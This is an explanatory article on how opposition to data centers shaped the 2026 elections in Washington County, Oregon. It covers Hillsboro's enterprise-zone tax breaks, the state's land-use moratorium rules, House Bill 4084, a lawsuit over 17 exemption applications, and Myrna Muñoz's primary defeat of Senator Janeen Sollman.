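# Opposition to data centers in the 2026 elections in Washington County, Oregon

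## The county, its data centers and the offices on the ballot

In November 2026, candidates who had campaigned against data centers and the tax breaks data center companies receive won most of the contested offices in Washington County, Oregon. The county, just west of Portland, has the state's densest cluster of data centers. These buildings house computer servers that store data and run online services, including AI, and they use a lot of electricity. Of the 17 candidates the local Democratic Party endorsed, 15 had won and another was ahead by 12 November, according to *Progressives dominate in Washington County elections* (2026), a report by Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB.

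Local reporters call the winning camp progressives and their opponents moderates. Most people in both camps are Democrats, and neither label is a party name. In *Fury over data centers drove progressives to flip Washington Co*, an article for the Portland newspaper Street Roots, Brannan (2026) credited the progressives' win to anger over data centers. OPB placed the result within a national swing to the left, largely in opposition to the Trump administration. These explanations could both be true, and the tally of 15 out of 17 does little to show which mattered more, because the party endorsed candidates for many kinds of office and only some of those candidates campaigned on data centers.

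### The county and its data centers

Washington County is Oregon's second most populous county and, in the description of OPB's *Commission races test progressive strength in Washington County* (2026), its most diverse. Nike and Intel are among its large employers, and its technology companies have earned the area the nickname "Silicon Forest". Republicans or business-friendly moderate Democrats led the region for years, as OPB's *Data centers, ICE and the DSA* (2026) recounted. (ICE is the federal immigration enforcement agency and the DSA is the Democratic Socialists of America; both were live issues in the same campaign.)

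The county's move away from the Republicans began well before the fight over data centers. The five-member commission that governs the county was solidly Republican for decades before 2018, according to *9 newcomers vie for 2 seats on the Washington County commission* (Bartholomew, 2026). By the spring of 2026, Jerry Willey was the only Republican left, and he did not run again.

Most of the dispute concerns Hillsboro, the county seat. Speaking for the city, Dan Dias told a state advisory committee in April 2026 that companies choosing a site consider affordable and reliable power, fiber connections, available land, tax incentives, skilled workers and closeness to customers, among other factors (Dias, 2026, *Data Centers and Hillsboro*). Hillsboro fits this general list well. Since 2006 it has had an enterprise zone, where qualifying businesses pay no property tax on new investment for three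 to five years. Undersea cables that come ashore on the Oregon coast connect to networks in the city. Many of the customers are also nearby. The City of Hillsboro cites a 2025 study by the property firm Jones Lang LaSalle, which found that 80% of the city's data centers support technology industries, with cloud computing and telecommunications making up the rest.

The number of data centers depends on the date and on whether unfinished sites count. In March 2026 the city counted 18 sites on about 429 acres. Right Now Oregon's *Hillsboro expands data center discussion* (2026) reported in June that permit applications for three more projects had brought the total to 21 sites on about 470 acres, roughly 8% of the North Hillsboro Industrial Area. Sixteen of those sites, on 346 acres, were finished, and the other five, on 124 acres, were under construction or in permitting. A July city update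 put the total at 23 sites on 570 acres, according to Daily Tidings' *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now*. The number of finished sites was still 16, so all of the growth since June was in unfinished projects.

Published figures differ partly because sources label the sites loosely. Axios' *Oregon backlash to data centers grows* described all 21 sites as completed or under construction, but the city's total included sites that were still seeking permits. The city also counts sites, so anyone who counts buildings or tenants will get a higher number. One site may hold several buildings and many tenants, because the most common type in Hillsboro is the colocation center, where one owner rents out space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own equipment. Sites range from 3.5 to 95 acres.

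Data centers used about 111 million gallons of water in 2025, or 1.76% of Hillsboro's total demand, according to the city. That figure covers only about 14 sites, because a separate water district serves part of Hillsboro and the city has no numbers for it. Data centers get their electricity mainly from Portland General Electric, a utility that the state regulates, so neither the city nor the county sets their rates.

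### Who decides what

Four sets of elected officials have some power over data centers in the county, and none of them approves projects one by one.

In Hillsboro, the city council writes the land-use code. The code allows data centers in most industrial zones but limits or prohibits them in some newer industrial areas. Where the code allows a data center, city staff decide the application after a public notice, and opponents can appeal. The council's power lies mainly in changing the code, which it can do only after a public hearing at the city's planning commission, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro*.

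Tax breaks work in much the same way. The council sets the boundary of the local enterprise zone and can add local conditions, such as minimum wages, in coordination with other taxing districts and subject to state approval. Staff must then approve every application that meets the rules in force on the day the company applies, and the council has no vote on individual exemptions. Companies therefore have a reason to apply early when they expect stricter rules.

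The county commission has limited power over where data centers are built. Under the charter of Washington County (2020), it can zone land only outside cities, and its regulations generally don't apply inside them. About 93% of the land outside cities is rural, where county rules bar data centers, and Daily Tidings reported that only eight parcels met the zoning criteria, all of them already developed. The commission has more influence over tax breaks, because the county co-sponsors the Hillsboro enterprise zone. In 2026, land-use advocates sued both the county and Hillsboro over the zone's tax exemptions.

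The legislature sets the overall rules. Enterprise zones exist under a state program that expires in 2032 unless lawmakers renew it. In 2025 lawmakers passed the POWER Act, which the state's Public Utility Commission enforces. It created a separate rate category for very large electricity users so that households would not cover those users' costs. In 2026 lawmakers passed a one-year halt on new enterprise zone exemptions for data centers. The governor can sign or veto such bills and has an advisory committee on data centers, which Dias addressed.

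| Who | Land use | Tax breaks and power costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hillsboro City Council | Writes the land-use code inside the city; can pause applications there | Sets the local zone's boundary and extra conditions |
| County commission | Writes the code for land outside cities; can pause applications there | Co-sponsors the Hillsboro zone |
| Legislature | Sets the rules for local pauses; could order a statewide one | Writes the enterprise zone law and the law on electricity rates |
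| Governor | Signs or vetoes land-use bills | Signs or vetoes tax and energy bills |

### How a land-use moratorium works

People in Oregon used the word "moratorium" for several different things in 2026. In a land-use moratorium, a city or county temporarily stops accepting applications to build a given kind of project. The tax-break moratorium is the state's one-year halt on tax exemptions, which began in June 2026 and does not stop anyone from building. The three-year state moratorium is a proposal to halt new large data centers across Oregon, and the legislature had not enacted it as of early December 2026.

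Only the land-use moratorium has a standing procedure in state law, set out in sections 197.505 to 197.540 of the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statutes*. Most of the procedure dates from 1980. Lawmakers wrote it partly because they were wary of moratoriums. They stated in their findings that local moratoriums can hurt property owners and the housing and economic goals of neighboring governments, but that limited ones may be "both necessary and desirable".

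A city or county that wants a moratorium must notify the state's Department of Land Conservation and Development in writing at least 45 days before the final public hearing. It must then hold that hearing and adopt written findings that justify the moratorium. The findings are the hardest requirement to meet, and the law allows two kinds of justification.

One way is to show that new development would cause a shortage of public facilities, for instance by exceeding the remaining capacity of existing ones. The government then has 60 days to adopt a program to fix the shortage. The moratorium can last six months from the date of that program, and the government can extend it up to three times, by up to six months each time, for a maximum total of a little over two years.

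The other way is to show a "compelling need". On urban land, or land due to become urban, the government must find that:

- existing rules cannot prevent "irrevocable public harm" from development in the affected area;
- the pause is narrow enough that it does not unreasonably restrict the supply of housing or of commercial and industrial buildings;
- other ways of reaching the same goal are unsatisfactory;
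- the harm from doing nothing outweighs the effects on other local governments;
- it has the resources to finish the new rules before the pause ends.

A compelling-need moratorium on urban land lasts at most 120 days unless extended. To extend it, the government must give the department 14 days' notice, hold another hearing, and find that the problem still exists and that it is making reasonable progress. Each extension can last up to six months. The statute doesn't limit the number of these extensions, but it allows only three for a facilities moratorium. For rural land, the required findings differ somewhat and the 120-day limit does not apply.

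Hillsboro followed this procedure in the summer of 2026. *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (Bartholomew, 2026) reported that the city council voted unanimously on 27 July for a 120-day halt on data center applications, the first by any Oregon city. To vote on that date, the city had to send its notice by 12 June. The halt covers large battery storage facilities and new or expanded data centers that are the main use of a site. Projects that had already applied could go ahead, according to *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (City of Hillsboro, 2026). The 120 days ran out on 24 November, and a full six-month extension from that date would last until late May 2027.

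The City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026) explains that the city's legal findings "do not conclude" that data centers harm the local environment or economy, only that there are enough open questions to justify taking time to study them. An opponent of the city's position could argue that open questions do not meet the compelling-need test, which depends on whether existing rules can prevent irrevocable harm.

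Such an opponent could challenge a moratorium only before the Land Use Board of Appeals, a state body that reviews local planning decisions. The statute bars county-level circuit courts from hearing such cases. The board relies on the local government's record and must accept factual findings supported by substantial evidence, but it can strike down a moratorium that did not meet the legal requirements. Amending a moratorium is also slow. The Oregon Court of Appeals held in a 2008 case about Portland, which Public.Law's *ORS 197.520* summarizes, that a government must repeat the adoption procedure to make changes.

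If a local government makes a practice of delaying permits that its own code allows, state law requires it to adopt either a formal moratorium or a plan for its public facilities. These rules bind only cities, counties and special districts, so the legislature could order a statewide pause of any length by passing a bill.

### The election calendar

County commissioners serve staggered four-year terms. Voters in Districts 1 and 3 elect their commissioners in presidential election years. The chair, whom the whole county elects, and the commissioners for Districts 2 and 4 run in midterm years, so three of the five seats were on the ballot in 2026.

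The seats are nonpartisan, so ballots show no party labels, though in practice the parties endorse candidates. All the candidates for a seat run in a single May primary. Under state law, a candidate who wins a majority in May takes the office, and otherwise the top two go to a November runoff (Public.Law, *ORS 249.088*). In the first results from the May primary for chair, Pam Treece had about 38% of the vote, Nafisa Fai 34% and Jenny Kamprath 28% (News in the Grove, 2026). Nobody had a majority, so Treece and Fai, both sitting commissioners, went to a runoff. The District 4 race also went to a runoff.

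Elections to the legislature are partisan. Voters choose each party's nominee in the May primary, and in a district that leans heavily toward one party, the primary can decide who wins the seat.

The winners take office in early January 2027, and the county commission holds its organizational meeting at its first regular session that month. The commission needs three votes to take any action, so a new chair cannot change county policy alone. Except in an emergency, the commission must wait 14 days after introducing an ordinance before enacting it, and the ordinance takes effect at least 30 days after that.

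If Fai won the race for chair, she would leave her District 1 seat empty with two years left in her term. The charter gives the remaining commissioners 60 days to appoint a replacement, who would serve until the term ends. They would still need three votes, even though the board would have only four members.

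## The property tax breaks and the 17 applications of 2026

The tax breaks that these candidates campaigned against come from Oregon's enterprise zone program, which the legislature created in 1985 to attract business investment. The state now has 73 enterprise zones, 55 rural and 18 urban, according to a briefing for lawmakers, *HB 4084 C Staff Measure Summary* (McDonald, 2026). *Data centers are cut — for now — from a bill* (VanderHart, 2026) reports that data centers account for most of the tax that companies avoid through the zones, largely because the centers cost so much to build and equip.

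### How an exemption works

To qualify, a company must mainly serve other businesses, for example through manufacturing, shipping or information technology. It must also invest at least $1 million in the northern industrial part of Hillsboro's zone, or $250,000 elsewhere in the zone. According to the City of Hillsboro's *Hillsboro Enterprise Zone Program* (2025), a company new to the city must add one full-time permanent job, and a company already there must raise its employment in the zone by 10%. Neither hiring requirement grows with the size of the investment, so a company new to the city needs only one hire even for a $1 billion data center.

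In return, the company's new buildings and equipment are exempt for three years, or for up to five if it meets a higher wage standard. Land and anything else already on the tax rolls stay taxable.

The company's average hourly wage must be at least 102% of Oregon's minimum wage for the first three years and 125% for years four and five. In 2025 those floors came to $16.63 and $20.38 an hour, or about $34,600 and $42,400 a year for full-time work. Benefits must at least match the national average. "This is not the definition of a living wage," a resident, Charolyn Concepcion, told the city council in June 2026 (Bartholomew, 2026, *Hillsboro residents push back on ‘data center explosion’*). As for actual pay, Dirk Knudsen, a real estate broker who edits the Hillsboro Herald, a local news site, said some workers had told him they couldn't earn more than about $35,000 to $50,000 a year (Oregon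 Center for Public Policy, 2026, *We’ve Been Very Foolish*, podcast interview).

Hillsboro takes back part of the saving through the community service fee. The fee depends on how much tax the company avoids for each job at the site:

- Below $20,000 a year per job, the company pays no fee for three years, then 25% of the avoided tax in years four and five.
- At $20,000 or more per job, it pays 33% for three years, then 50%.

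A separate school support fee takes another 15% of the avoided tax in years four and five, however many people the company employs.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company new to Hillsboro spends $100 million on a building and servers and employs ten people there. At $17 per $1,000 of value, the sample rate in the city's program summary, it would owe $1.7 million a year in tax without an exemption. (Knudsen put the local rate at about $16.) That is $170,000 per job, so the company would pay the higher fee.

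| Illustration: $100 million investment, ten jobs | Three-year exemption | Five-year exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax avoided | $5.10 million | $8.50 million |
| Community service fee | $1.68 million | $3.38 million |
| School support fee | None | $0.51 million |
| Tax forgone after both fees | $3.42 million | $4.61 million |

The company would also pay a one-time application fee of $50,000, the maximum. It would need more than 85 employees to get the lower community service fee. Most of the benefit comes in the first three years, because in years four and five the two fees together equal 65% of the saving. The example assumes the property keeps its value. Servers lose value quickly, so in practice both the avoided tax and the fees would shrink.

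The city, the county, schools and other local districts share property tax revenue, but the community service fee goes to the city, which spends it on job training, small business support and scholarships rather than general services. The county therefore gets no direct replacement for the tax it loses, and schools get only the 15% fee at the end.

When an exemption ends, the buildings become permanently taxable. Equipment must spend at least one year on the tax rolls before the company replaces it. The same asset can't be exempt twice, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers*, but replacement equipment counts as a new investment and can qualify for its own exemption. If the rules stayed the same, a company that replaced its servers every six years could pay property tax on them only one year in six.

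### How much tax data centers avoid

Published totals for the tax breaks run from $84 million to nearly half a billion dollars, mostly because they cover different areas. For Hillsboro's zone, Willamette Week's *Opponents Sue to Block 17 Proposed Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026) gave $84 million for 2026. Tualatin Riverkeepers' *Data Centers* (2026), a fact sheet from a local conservation group, gave $85 million. An Oregon Capital Chronicle article republished by Philomath News put all of Washington County at nearly $90 million in 2025 and about the same in 2026. These figures are consistent because Oregon's property tax year runs from July to June, so the same tax bills can be dated to either year.

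VanderHart, citing The Oregonian, reported that data centers saved more than $45 million through such zones in one year and $85 million the next.

Knudsen's own estimate for Hillsboro is higher, at $117 million to $125 million a year, according to the land-use nonprofit 1000 Friends of Oregon (2026). A rough calculation from city data gives a similar figure. Data center companies had exempt property with a market value of about $7.2 billion in 2025, and a tax of $17 per $1,000 on that would be about $122 million. This is probably too high, because Oregon taxes property on its assessed value, which is often below market value.

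The $450 million total is statewide and covers three state property tax programs that data centers use: standard enterprise zones, long-term rural zones, where an exemption can last 15 years, and the Strategic Investment Program. Tax Fairness Oregon, an advocacy group, told lawmakers in early 2026 that data centers were getting more than $457 million a year in Oregon tax breaks, up from $330 million the year before. Hillsboro's share is a little under a fifth of that.

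The Street Roots figure is harder to reconcile. In December, Brannan wrote that local governments had promised data centers "nearly half a billion dollars in secretive tax breaks in 2026 alone". The $450 million in the headline of an earlier article, *How revelations like $450M tax breaks created a powerful opposition movement* (Brannan, 2026), matches the annual statewide total. If the December figure is the same one, it covers all exemptions in force across Oregon in a year, including many that companies won earlier, and "promised" is the wrong word. It could instead estimate what new deals will be worth over their full length. The Oregonian reported that companies in Washington County would save hundreds of millions of dollars in the years to come. Either way, the figure is not the amount the county's governments gave up in 2026.

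### Jobs, revenue and schools

The figure critics cite most comes from Tualatin Riverkeepers, which reported that 11 major data center operators with property tax breaks in Washington County had a total of 284 jobs in the 2025–26 tax year. Dividing $85 million in avoided tax by 284 gives nearly $300,000 per job, before counting the fees the companies pay. If every operator paid the 33% community service fee, the net cost would still be about $200,000 per job each year.

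The City of Hillsboro cites a 2025 study by the accounting firm PwC, which credited Oregon's data centers with 9,310 direct jobs in 2023 and another 38,380 at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their pay. PwC's count can't refute the critics' figure, because it covers the whole state and doesn't separate data centers with tax breaks from those without.

The zone's own history is a better comparison. The City of Hillsboro announced in 2015 that the zone had attracted about $1.3 billion in investment since 2006 and had created or kept more than 1,750 full-time jobs, or about one job for every $740,000. The data centers have $7.2 billion of exempt property and 284 jobs, or about one job for every $25 million. The first calculation uses money invested and the second uses market value, but the gap of more than thirty times is too large for that difference to explain.

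Data centers create a lot of construction work. Knudsen, who thinks the tax breaks were a mistake, said that building the sites employed hundreds and at times thousands of people and had been great for unions and electricians. He added that many of them came from out of state and that the workers left when the buildings were finished. A carpenter at the June council meeting said the companies weren't offering local training or career development.

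The city has a stronger case on revenue. Data center companies and their tenants owed about $61.1 million in property tax in 2025 even with the exemptions, and they will owe more as exemptions end. Knudsen said top city officials had described the data centers to him as ATMs that would eventually start paying out, and he agreed that the long-term revenue would be good for Hillsboro. The industry has argued more broadly that it pays its way, in advertisements by the group Oregon Connects. Philomath News reported that the group belongs to a network that the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, set up in several states.

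The exemption cost the public money only if the companies would have come without it. Otherwise, Hillsboro gave up tax it would never have collected, and it gains revenue later. Knudsen believes they would have come anyway, mainly because of the undersea cables. The Portland Mercury noted that Oregon also has no sales tax, which makes it cheaper to equip a data center there than almost anywhere else in the world. Dias included tax incentives in the list of site-selection factors he gave the state committee, but he did not rank the factors. This evidence doesn't settle the question, but it suggests that Hillsboro had more bargaining power than its fee schedule reflects.

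The tax breaks reduce school funding well beyond Hillsboro. Oregon counts a district's local property tax when it calculates how much state money the district should receive, so most of a shortfall in one district is absorbed by the State School Fund, which supports districts across Oregon. This is why a statewide teachers' union objected to tax breaks in one city. It also means that Knudsen's figure of more than $140 million in losses to the Hillsboro School District over a few years probably overstates the harm to that district alone.

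Tammy Carpenter, a school board member in neighboring Beaverton and a candidate for the legislature, argued that the tax breaks were hurting her school district too. The district had recently cut dozens of positions and closed a school, according to Courthouse News' *Paradise paved*. It is unclear how much of its shortfall came from data centers. The subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First found that 191 Oregon school and education service districts lost $275 million to property tax exemptions in 2024, but that total includes exemptions for every kind of business.

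### House Bill 4084

The tax-break moratorium began as an amendment to House Bill 4084. Governor Tina Kotek wanted the bill to speed up state permits and extend some enterprise zone tax exemptions to as long as ten years. In late February 2026, she said she would not support excluding data centers.

Some members of her own party disagreed. State Senator Jeff Golden, a Democrat who co-chaired an economic development subcommittee, indicated he would propose barring data centers and cryptocurrency mines from the tax breaks. The bill then came off his committee's agenda and moved to another budget committee. There, Representative Nancy Nathanson proposed a temporary halt instead, and a subcommittee approved it on 2 March. Kotek's office said the same day that she supported the change. According to the Portland Tribune's *Oregon would temporarily bar expanded tax benefits for data centers* (2026),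 the halt was mainly meant to give the governor's data center advisory committee, which had met only once, time to make recommendations before the 2027 session.

Most of the objections came from rural Oregon. Alexandra Ring, a lobbyist for the League of Oregon Cities, said data centers had brought hundreds of living-wage jobs to towns such as Prineville and Hermiston, KTVZ reported. Senator Mike McLane, a Republican from central Oregon, said local governments should decide which projects deserved a tax break.

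When the full budget committee voted, the only no came from Janeen Sollman, a Democratic senator from Hillsboro who went on to lose her primary in May. The vote was on the whole bill, so it doesn't show what she thought of the halt. The House passed the bill on 4 March and the Senate on 6 March, and it took effect on 5 June, according to FastDemocracy (2026). (The City of Hillsboro gives the start of the moratorium as 6 June.)

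This halt has no fixed end date, though people usually call it a one-year moratorium. The Oregon Legislature's *House Amendments to B-Engrossed House Bill 4084* (2026) bars zones from authorizing new data center exemptions until 90 days after the 2027 legislative session ends. If lawmakers finish in late June, the halt will last until late September 2027, almost sixteen months in all. By McDonald's account, the amendment also stops data centers from extending an exemption beyond three years. That limit doesn't expire with the moratorium.

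Under the law, data centers that already had exemptions kept them, as did planned projects with approval, and companies could still apply to the Strategic Investment Program, according to *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In July, Hillsboro's council paused new agreements under that program for 180 days. Proposals to end the tax breaks altogether came later.

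The law also gave companies three months' notice. The old rules still applied between the final vote and the start of the moratorium.

### The 17 applications

Hillsboro received 17 enterprise zone applications for data centers from the bill's passage in March to early May. The city said anyone applying after 7 May was unlikely to get through the process in time. *Hillsboro data center fight heads to court* (Bartholomew, 2026) listed Adobe, CoreWeave, Dropbox, Flexential, NTT and QTS among the applicants, and Willamette Week also named Nvidia.

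The 17 applications were for tax exemptions, though some news reports wrongly described them as 17 new data centers. They came from eight companies and covered 11 sites. Seven of the sites already had data centers, where the owners planned new investment. The other four were vacant, and companies would still need land-use approval and building permits for them.

The city's economic development director manages the zone and signs the agreements. The county also reviewed the applications. State law requires a zone to post an agreement's terms online for 21 days before the agreement takes effect but forbids the zone to name the company, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Enterprise Zone Agreements with Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026). Residents who looked up the notices therefore couldn't see who was getting the tax break.

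City staff said they had to approve applications that qualified. Patrick Preston, a spokesperson for the city manager, said rejecting them before the moratorium began would have been illegal. He said the legislature could have let local governments refuse them during those months but did not.

This is a reasonable defense of the staff, provided the applications really did qualify. It is a weaker defense of the council, which had last updated the zone's local conditions in 2017 and could have sought state approval for higher wages or fees years before the rush of applications. The council has since asked staff for options to update the community service fee, according to the City of Hillsboro.

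Residents were angriest about how long some of the deals would last. The Oregonian revealed in May that several would run for decades. Opponents say that officials approved five exemptions for NTT through a single application, and that parts of the company's expansion could go untaxed until 2051. The city says that no exemption lasts more than five years. Both statements can be true, because each exemption covers a different phase of construction or equipment, and the phases follow one another. Buildings from the first phase would go on the tax rolls while later phases were still exempt. But a company with this kind of agreement is assured in 2026 of tax breaks on property it may not build or buy until the 2040s.

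The applications also bear on whether Hillsboro needed to offer exemptions. Ten were for sites that companies had already bought for data centers, and seven were for data centers already in operation, so these exemptions can't have drawn the companies to Hillsboro. They may still have affected how much the companies invested, and some companies may have bought land there expecting an exemption.

### The lawsuit

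On 22 June 2026, 1000 Friends of Oregon and other plaintiffs sued the companies, the city, the county and the officials responsible for the agreements, asking the Washington County Circuit Court to cancel the approvals. The other plaintiffs included the Oregon Education Association (the state's largest teachers' union), Tax Fairness Oregon, Tualatin Riverkeepers and several local farmers. Two plaintiffs, Carpenter and Hillsboro city councilor Kipperlyn Sinclair, were candidates in the November election. Sinclair was running for the county commission.

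The case is a petition for a writ of review, which asks a court to check whether a public body acted lawfully. The plaintiffs make several claims:

- Staff approved the applications without the public notice that the law requires.
- Staff acted without authorization or oversight from the city council and the county commission.
- Staff had no power to grant exemptions that outlast the program. The state's enterprise zone law expires in 2032 and Hillsboro's zone in 2028, yet most of the 17 applications run past 2032.
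- The deals don't serve the program's purpose. Sinclair argued that the zone joins wealthy industrial areas to poorer neighborhoods, and so uses the hardship of those neighborhoods to justify subsidies that don't help them.

The county said it had reviewed the applications "consistent with the law" and declined to say more during the case. The city said its staff had to approve any application that met the requirements. That answers the complaint about haste fairly directly, but not the claim about expiry dates, because that dispute is over whether an exemption that would begin after the law expires can meet the requirements at all.

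Approval doesn't guarantee that a company will get its tax break. In January 2026 the Oregon Tax Court ruled that a subsidiary of Digital Realty owed $3.42 million on two Hillsboro data centers because it had filed its exemption paperwork incorrectly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Center’s Property Tax Break Denial Affirmed by Oregon Judge* (2026). The new case challenges the agreements themselves rather than the paperwork.

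The lawsuit was before a judge in late July, and Jefferson Public Radio (2026) reported that it was still under way on 4 August. News coverage up to early December mentions no ruling. Jody Wiser, the founder of Tax Fairness Oregon and a plaintiff, said the aim was to block the new agreements, since the county would never recover the tax it had already lost. If the plaintiffs win, the companies would probably have to wait for the moratorium to end before applying again, and could then get at most three years of tax breaks.

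## The legislative races: Myrna Muñoz, Tammy Carpenter and the May primary

State senator Janeen Sollman lost her Democratic primary over data centers before Carpenter and the other plaintiffs went to court. Myrna Muñoz, a former teacher and school principal who works for the state education department, beat her by 51.7% to 46.1% on 19 May 2026 in Senate District 15, which covers Hillsboro, Forest Grove and Cornelius. Carpenter won the Democratic nomination the same day for House District 27, an open seat in and around Beaverton. Muñoz and Carpenter both belong to the Democratic Socialists of America.

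No Democratic legislator in Oregon had lost to a primary challenger since 2018, as VanderHart (2026) noted in *What does the primary's biggest legislative upset say*. Sollman, who had been in the legislature since 2017 and chaired the Senate's energy and environment committee, was also unlikely to lose over an environmental issue. Opponents of data centers objected to her mostly because of one bill.

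### Senate Bill 1586

In early 2026, Sollman sponsored a bill to open about 1,700 acres of farmland north of Hillsboro to industry. The land is close to Intel and other technology companies but outside the urban growth boundary, the line that limits how far the Portland area can spread. The bill would have bypassed the long public process usually needed to move that line. According to *Oregon senators court tech development near Hillsboro over farm group objections* (Figueroa, 2026), it would also have undone a 2014 deal in which Hillsboro officials agreed to keep the land in farming for fifty years while 1,000 acres elsewhere went to industry. Supporters, including Hillsboro Mayor Beach Pace, said the state needed the land to attract manufacturers of computer chips and medicines.

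The original bill would have put the whole tract inside the boundary at once. By mid-February the plan, as described in *SB 1586* (2026), a summary from the bill's backers, was to bring in 373 acres immediately and make the rest an "urban reserve", which the regional government could open to development later. The other 1,300 or so acres would still have lost their long-term protection as farmland, though news reports often described the change as a cut from 1,700 acres to 373.

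The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1586* (2026) would have banned data centers from the new industrial land "except as an accessory to or part of" a permitted use such as advanced manufacturing. That would have ruled out stand-alone data centers but allowed a chip maker to build one next to its factory. Sollman told a Senate hearing that a complete ban was unrealistic because large chip and biotech companies need their own data centers. Nellie McAdams, who runs the farmland group Oregon Agricultural Trust, replied that the bill didn't limit the number of data centers or how much land they could cover.

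Rob Harris, Hillsboro's council president and a lawyer for 40 years, supported the bill but had the same worry. He warned that a manufacturer could build a data center larger than it needed and rent out the rest (Harris, 2026, *Testimony in Support of SB 1586 with Proposed Amendments*). He asked lawmakers to define "accessory to" and "part of", and to ban companies on the land from selling data center services to unrelated businesses. Five days later, Sollman proposed an amendment that left the exception's wording unchanged (Oregon Legislature, 2026, *Proposed Amendments to Senate Bill 1586*).

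The original bill would also have extended the maximum enterprise zone tax exemption from five years to ten, the same change Governor Kotek wanted in House Bill 4084. The extension was not limited to manufacturers, so data centers could have used it. According to *SB 1586 -4 Staff Measure Summary* (Easton, 2026), a replacement draft that went to the committee on 18 February no longer included the extension.

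Opposition to the bill was strong before Muñoz announced her campaign. Diaz (2026) wrote in *We’ve done it before, we can do it again* that more than 200 people met in a Forest Grove church to organize against it just before the session began. Muñoz announced that she was running in the second week of February, according to News in the Grove's *Education consultant, sister of Oregon House representative will challenge Hillsboro Democrat* (2026). Lawmakers eventually received nearly 900 pieces of testimony, almost 90% of them against the bill, according to 1000 Friends of Oregon's *Grassroots effort defeats controversial urban growth boundary expansion and corporate tax breaks*. That group campaigned against the bill, and people who testify are not a sample of voters, but the number does show how well opponents had organized.

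Sollman dropped the bill on 3 March, eleven weeks before the primary, citing the feedback and the short time left to pass it (Figueroa, 2026, *Hillsboro will not get more industrial land for high tech, data centers*).

### Sollman's defense

Sollman said her opponents had told voters she would turn 1,700 acres of rich farmland into data centers, which she called "a totally unfair characterization of my record". She pointed out that the bill barred stand-alone data centers and that her opponent's sister, state representative Lesly Muñoz, had signed on as a sponsor. Lesly Muñoz's name is on the introduced bill.

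Sollman had also co-sponsored the POWER Act in 2025, which addressed data centers' electricity costs. By June 2026 the law had led to a proposed 29% rate increase for data centers, but state regulators had put it on hold, according to Willamette Week's *Data Center Backlash Decided an Oregon Senate Race in the Silicon Forest*. Voters had therefore seen little effect from the law when they cast their ballots.

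The rest of her environmental record was strong. She worked on a law that makes packaging companies help pay for recycling, and she led an update of the state's bottle deposit law. The Oregon League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scored her 100% for 2021–22, 86% for 2023–24 and 91% for 2025. The group named her its "Unsung Hero" in 2023 but spent $50,000 against her in 2026.

Lindsey Scholten, the group's director, praised Sollman's work on plastics but called her "too often a roadblock" on climate and clean energy, citing Senate Bill 1586. That criticism is hard to reconcile with her 91% score, unless the group mainly objected to how she ran her committee. A committee chair can hold up a bill before anyone votes on it, and a score based on votes would not reflect that.

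Her defense is less convincing on tax breaks. Sollman did give up the longer exemptions in her own bill after hearing from firefighters and building workers, among others, according to Willamette Week's *WW's May 2026 Endorsements* (2026). She also told VanderHart that similar concerns had led her to vote against the governor's bill. But she explained that vote differently at the time. The Portland Tribune reported in March that she couldn't support the governor's bill after being pressured to take expanded enterprise zones out of her own. That sounds more like a complaint about unequal treatment than an objection to the tax breaks.

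Her bill would have allowed data centers on farmland with no limit on their size, as claimed, but the claim that she wanted to cover 1,700 acres with them was false for every version of the bill.

### The unions, the money and the advertisements

By then Sollman had other opponents, for reasons unrelated to data centers. In 2025 she and Jeff Golden, who was not running again, were the only Democratic senators to vote against Senate Bill 916, which made Oregon the only state to give unemployment pay to striking public employees. Sollman said labor groups had explicitly threatened to retaliate if she opposed it. In 2026 she angered teachers' unions with Senate Bill 1555, a failed attempt to change how the state calculates what schools need. The unions said she had left them out of the discussion.

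By April, Muñoz had endorsements from the League of Conservation Voters, the Sierra Club and three of the state's largest labor groups. Oregon unions rarely endorse a challenger to a sitting Democrat, according to *Some Oregon Democrats get an unlikely primary foe* (VanderHart, 2026). Muñoz told VanderHart that she had supported Sollman in the past but began to change her mind after the vote on strike pay. "I didn't feel supported by my senator," she said.

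But in an advertisement that ran half a million times in the five weeks before the election, she said she would help people organize against data centers and added, "That's why I decided to run." She also said that a data center leaves land "poisoned", a much stronger claim than most critics of the bill had made to lawmakers. Days before the election, her campaign released an advertisement with the actor Jane Fonda, who called the race "a high-stakes local battle over data center expansion". It drew more than 50,000 views, about a tenth as many as the earlier one, so Fonda's fame probably mattered less than the months of mailers, speeches and online advertising on the same theme.

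Muñoz called for a moratorium on data centers in the county and an end to their tax breaks. Willamette Week, which endorsed Sollman, said Muñoz couldn't explain how she would achieve her goals and that union retribution was the simpler explanation for her campaign. Critics pointed out that her husband worked for Currie & Brown, a project management firm that helps build data centers.

At the end of March, Muñoz had reported less than $40,000 in donations, while Sollman had more than $240,000 on hand. By primary day the totals raised were $350,000 and $635,000, according to Willamette Week's *Sollman Narrowly Leads Labor-Backed Challenger in Battle to Retain Senate Seat* (2026). The largest known contributions on each side were:

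| Group | Candidate | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Service Employees International Union (SEIU) | Muñoz | About $150,000 |
| Oregon Education Association | Muñoz | More than $76,000, much of it as paid canvassing |
| Senate Democrats' political committee | Sollman | More than $200,000 |

The two unions thus provided nearly two-thirds of what Muñoz raised. SEIU also sent almost 100 volunteers to knock on doors for her, and its Local 503 said it had knocked on more than 27,000 doors and made 12,000 calls for Muñoz and Carpenter together (Shumway, 2026, *Washington County progressives, Clackamas County Republican grow leads in close legislative races*). Sollman still had far more money than Muñoz.

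Sollman gave two explanations for the result. In late May she attributed it mostly to her vote on strike pay. In June she told Willamette Week that she had knocked on 2,700 doors, that voters overwhelmingly wanted to talk about data centers, and that some asked, "Why do you love data centers?" The two explanations are compatible if the strike-pay vote brought in the unions and their money then helped spread a message about data centers. Most of the evidence supports this reading.

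### How the count changed

Sollman led on election night by 483 votes, with 52.4% to Muñoz's 44.8%. A third Democrat, Nelly Donis-Purcell, had 2.4%, according to News in the Grove's *Sollman holds early lead over Muñoz in SD 15 Dem primary* (2026). Two days later Muñoz was ahead by 682 votes, and Sollman conceded. Muñoz must have won the ballots counted in between by about 20 points.

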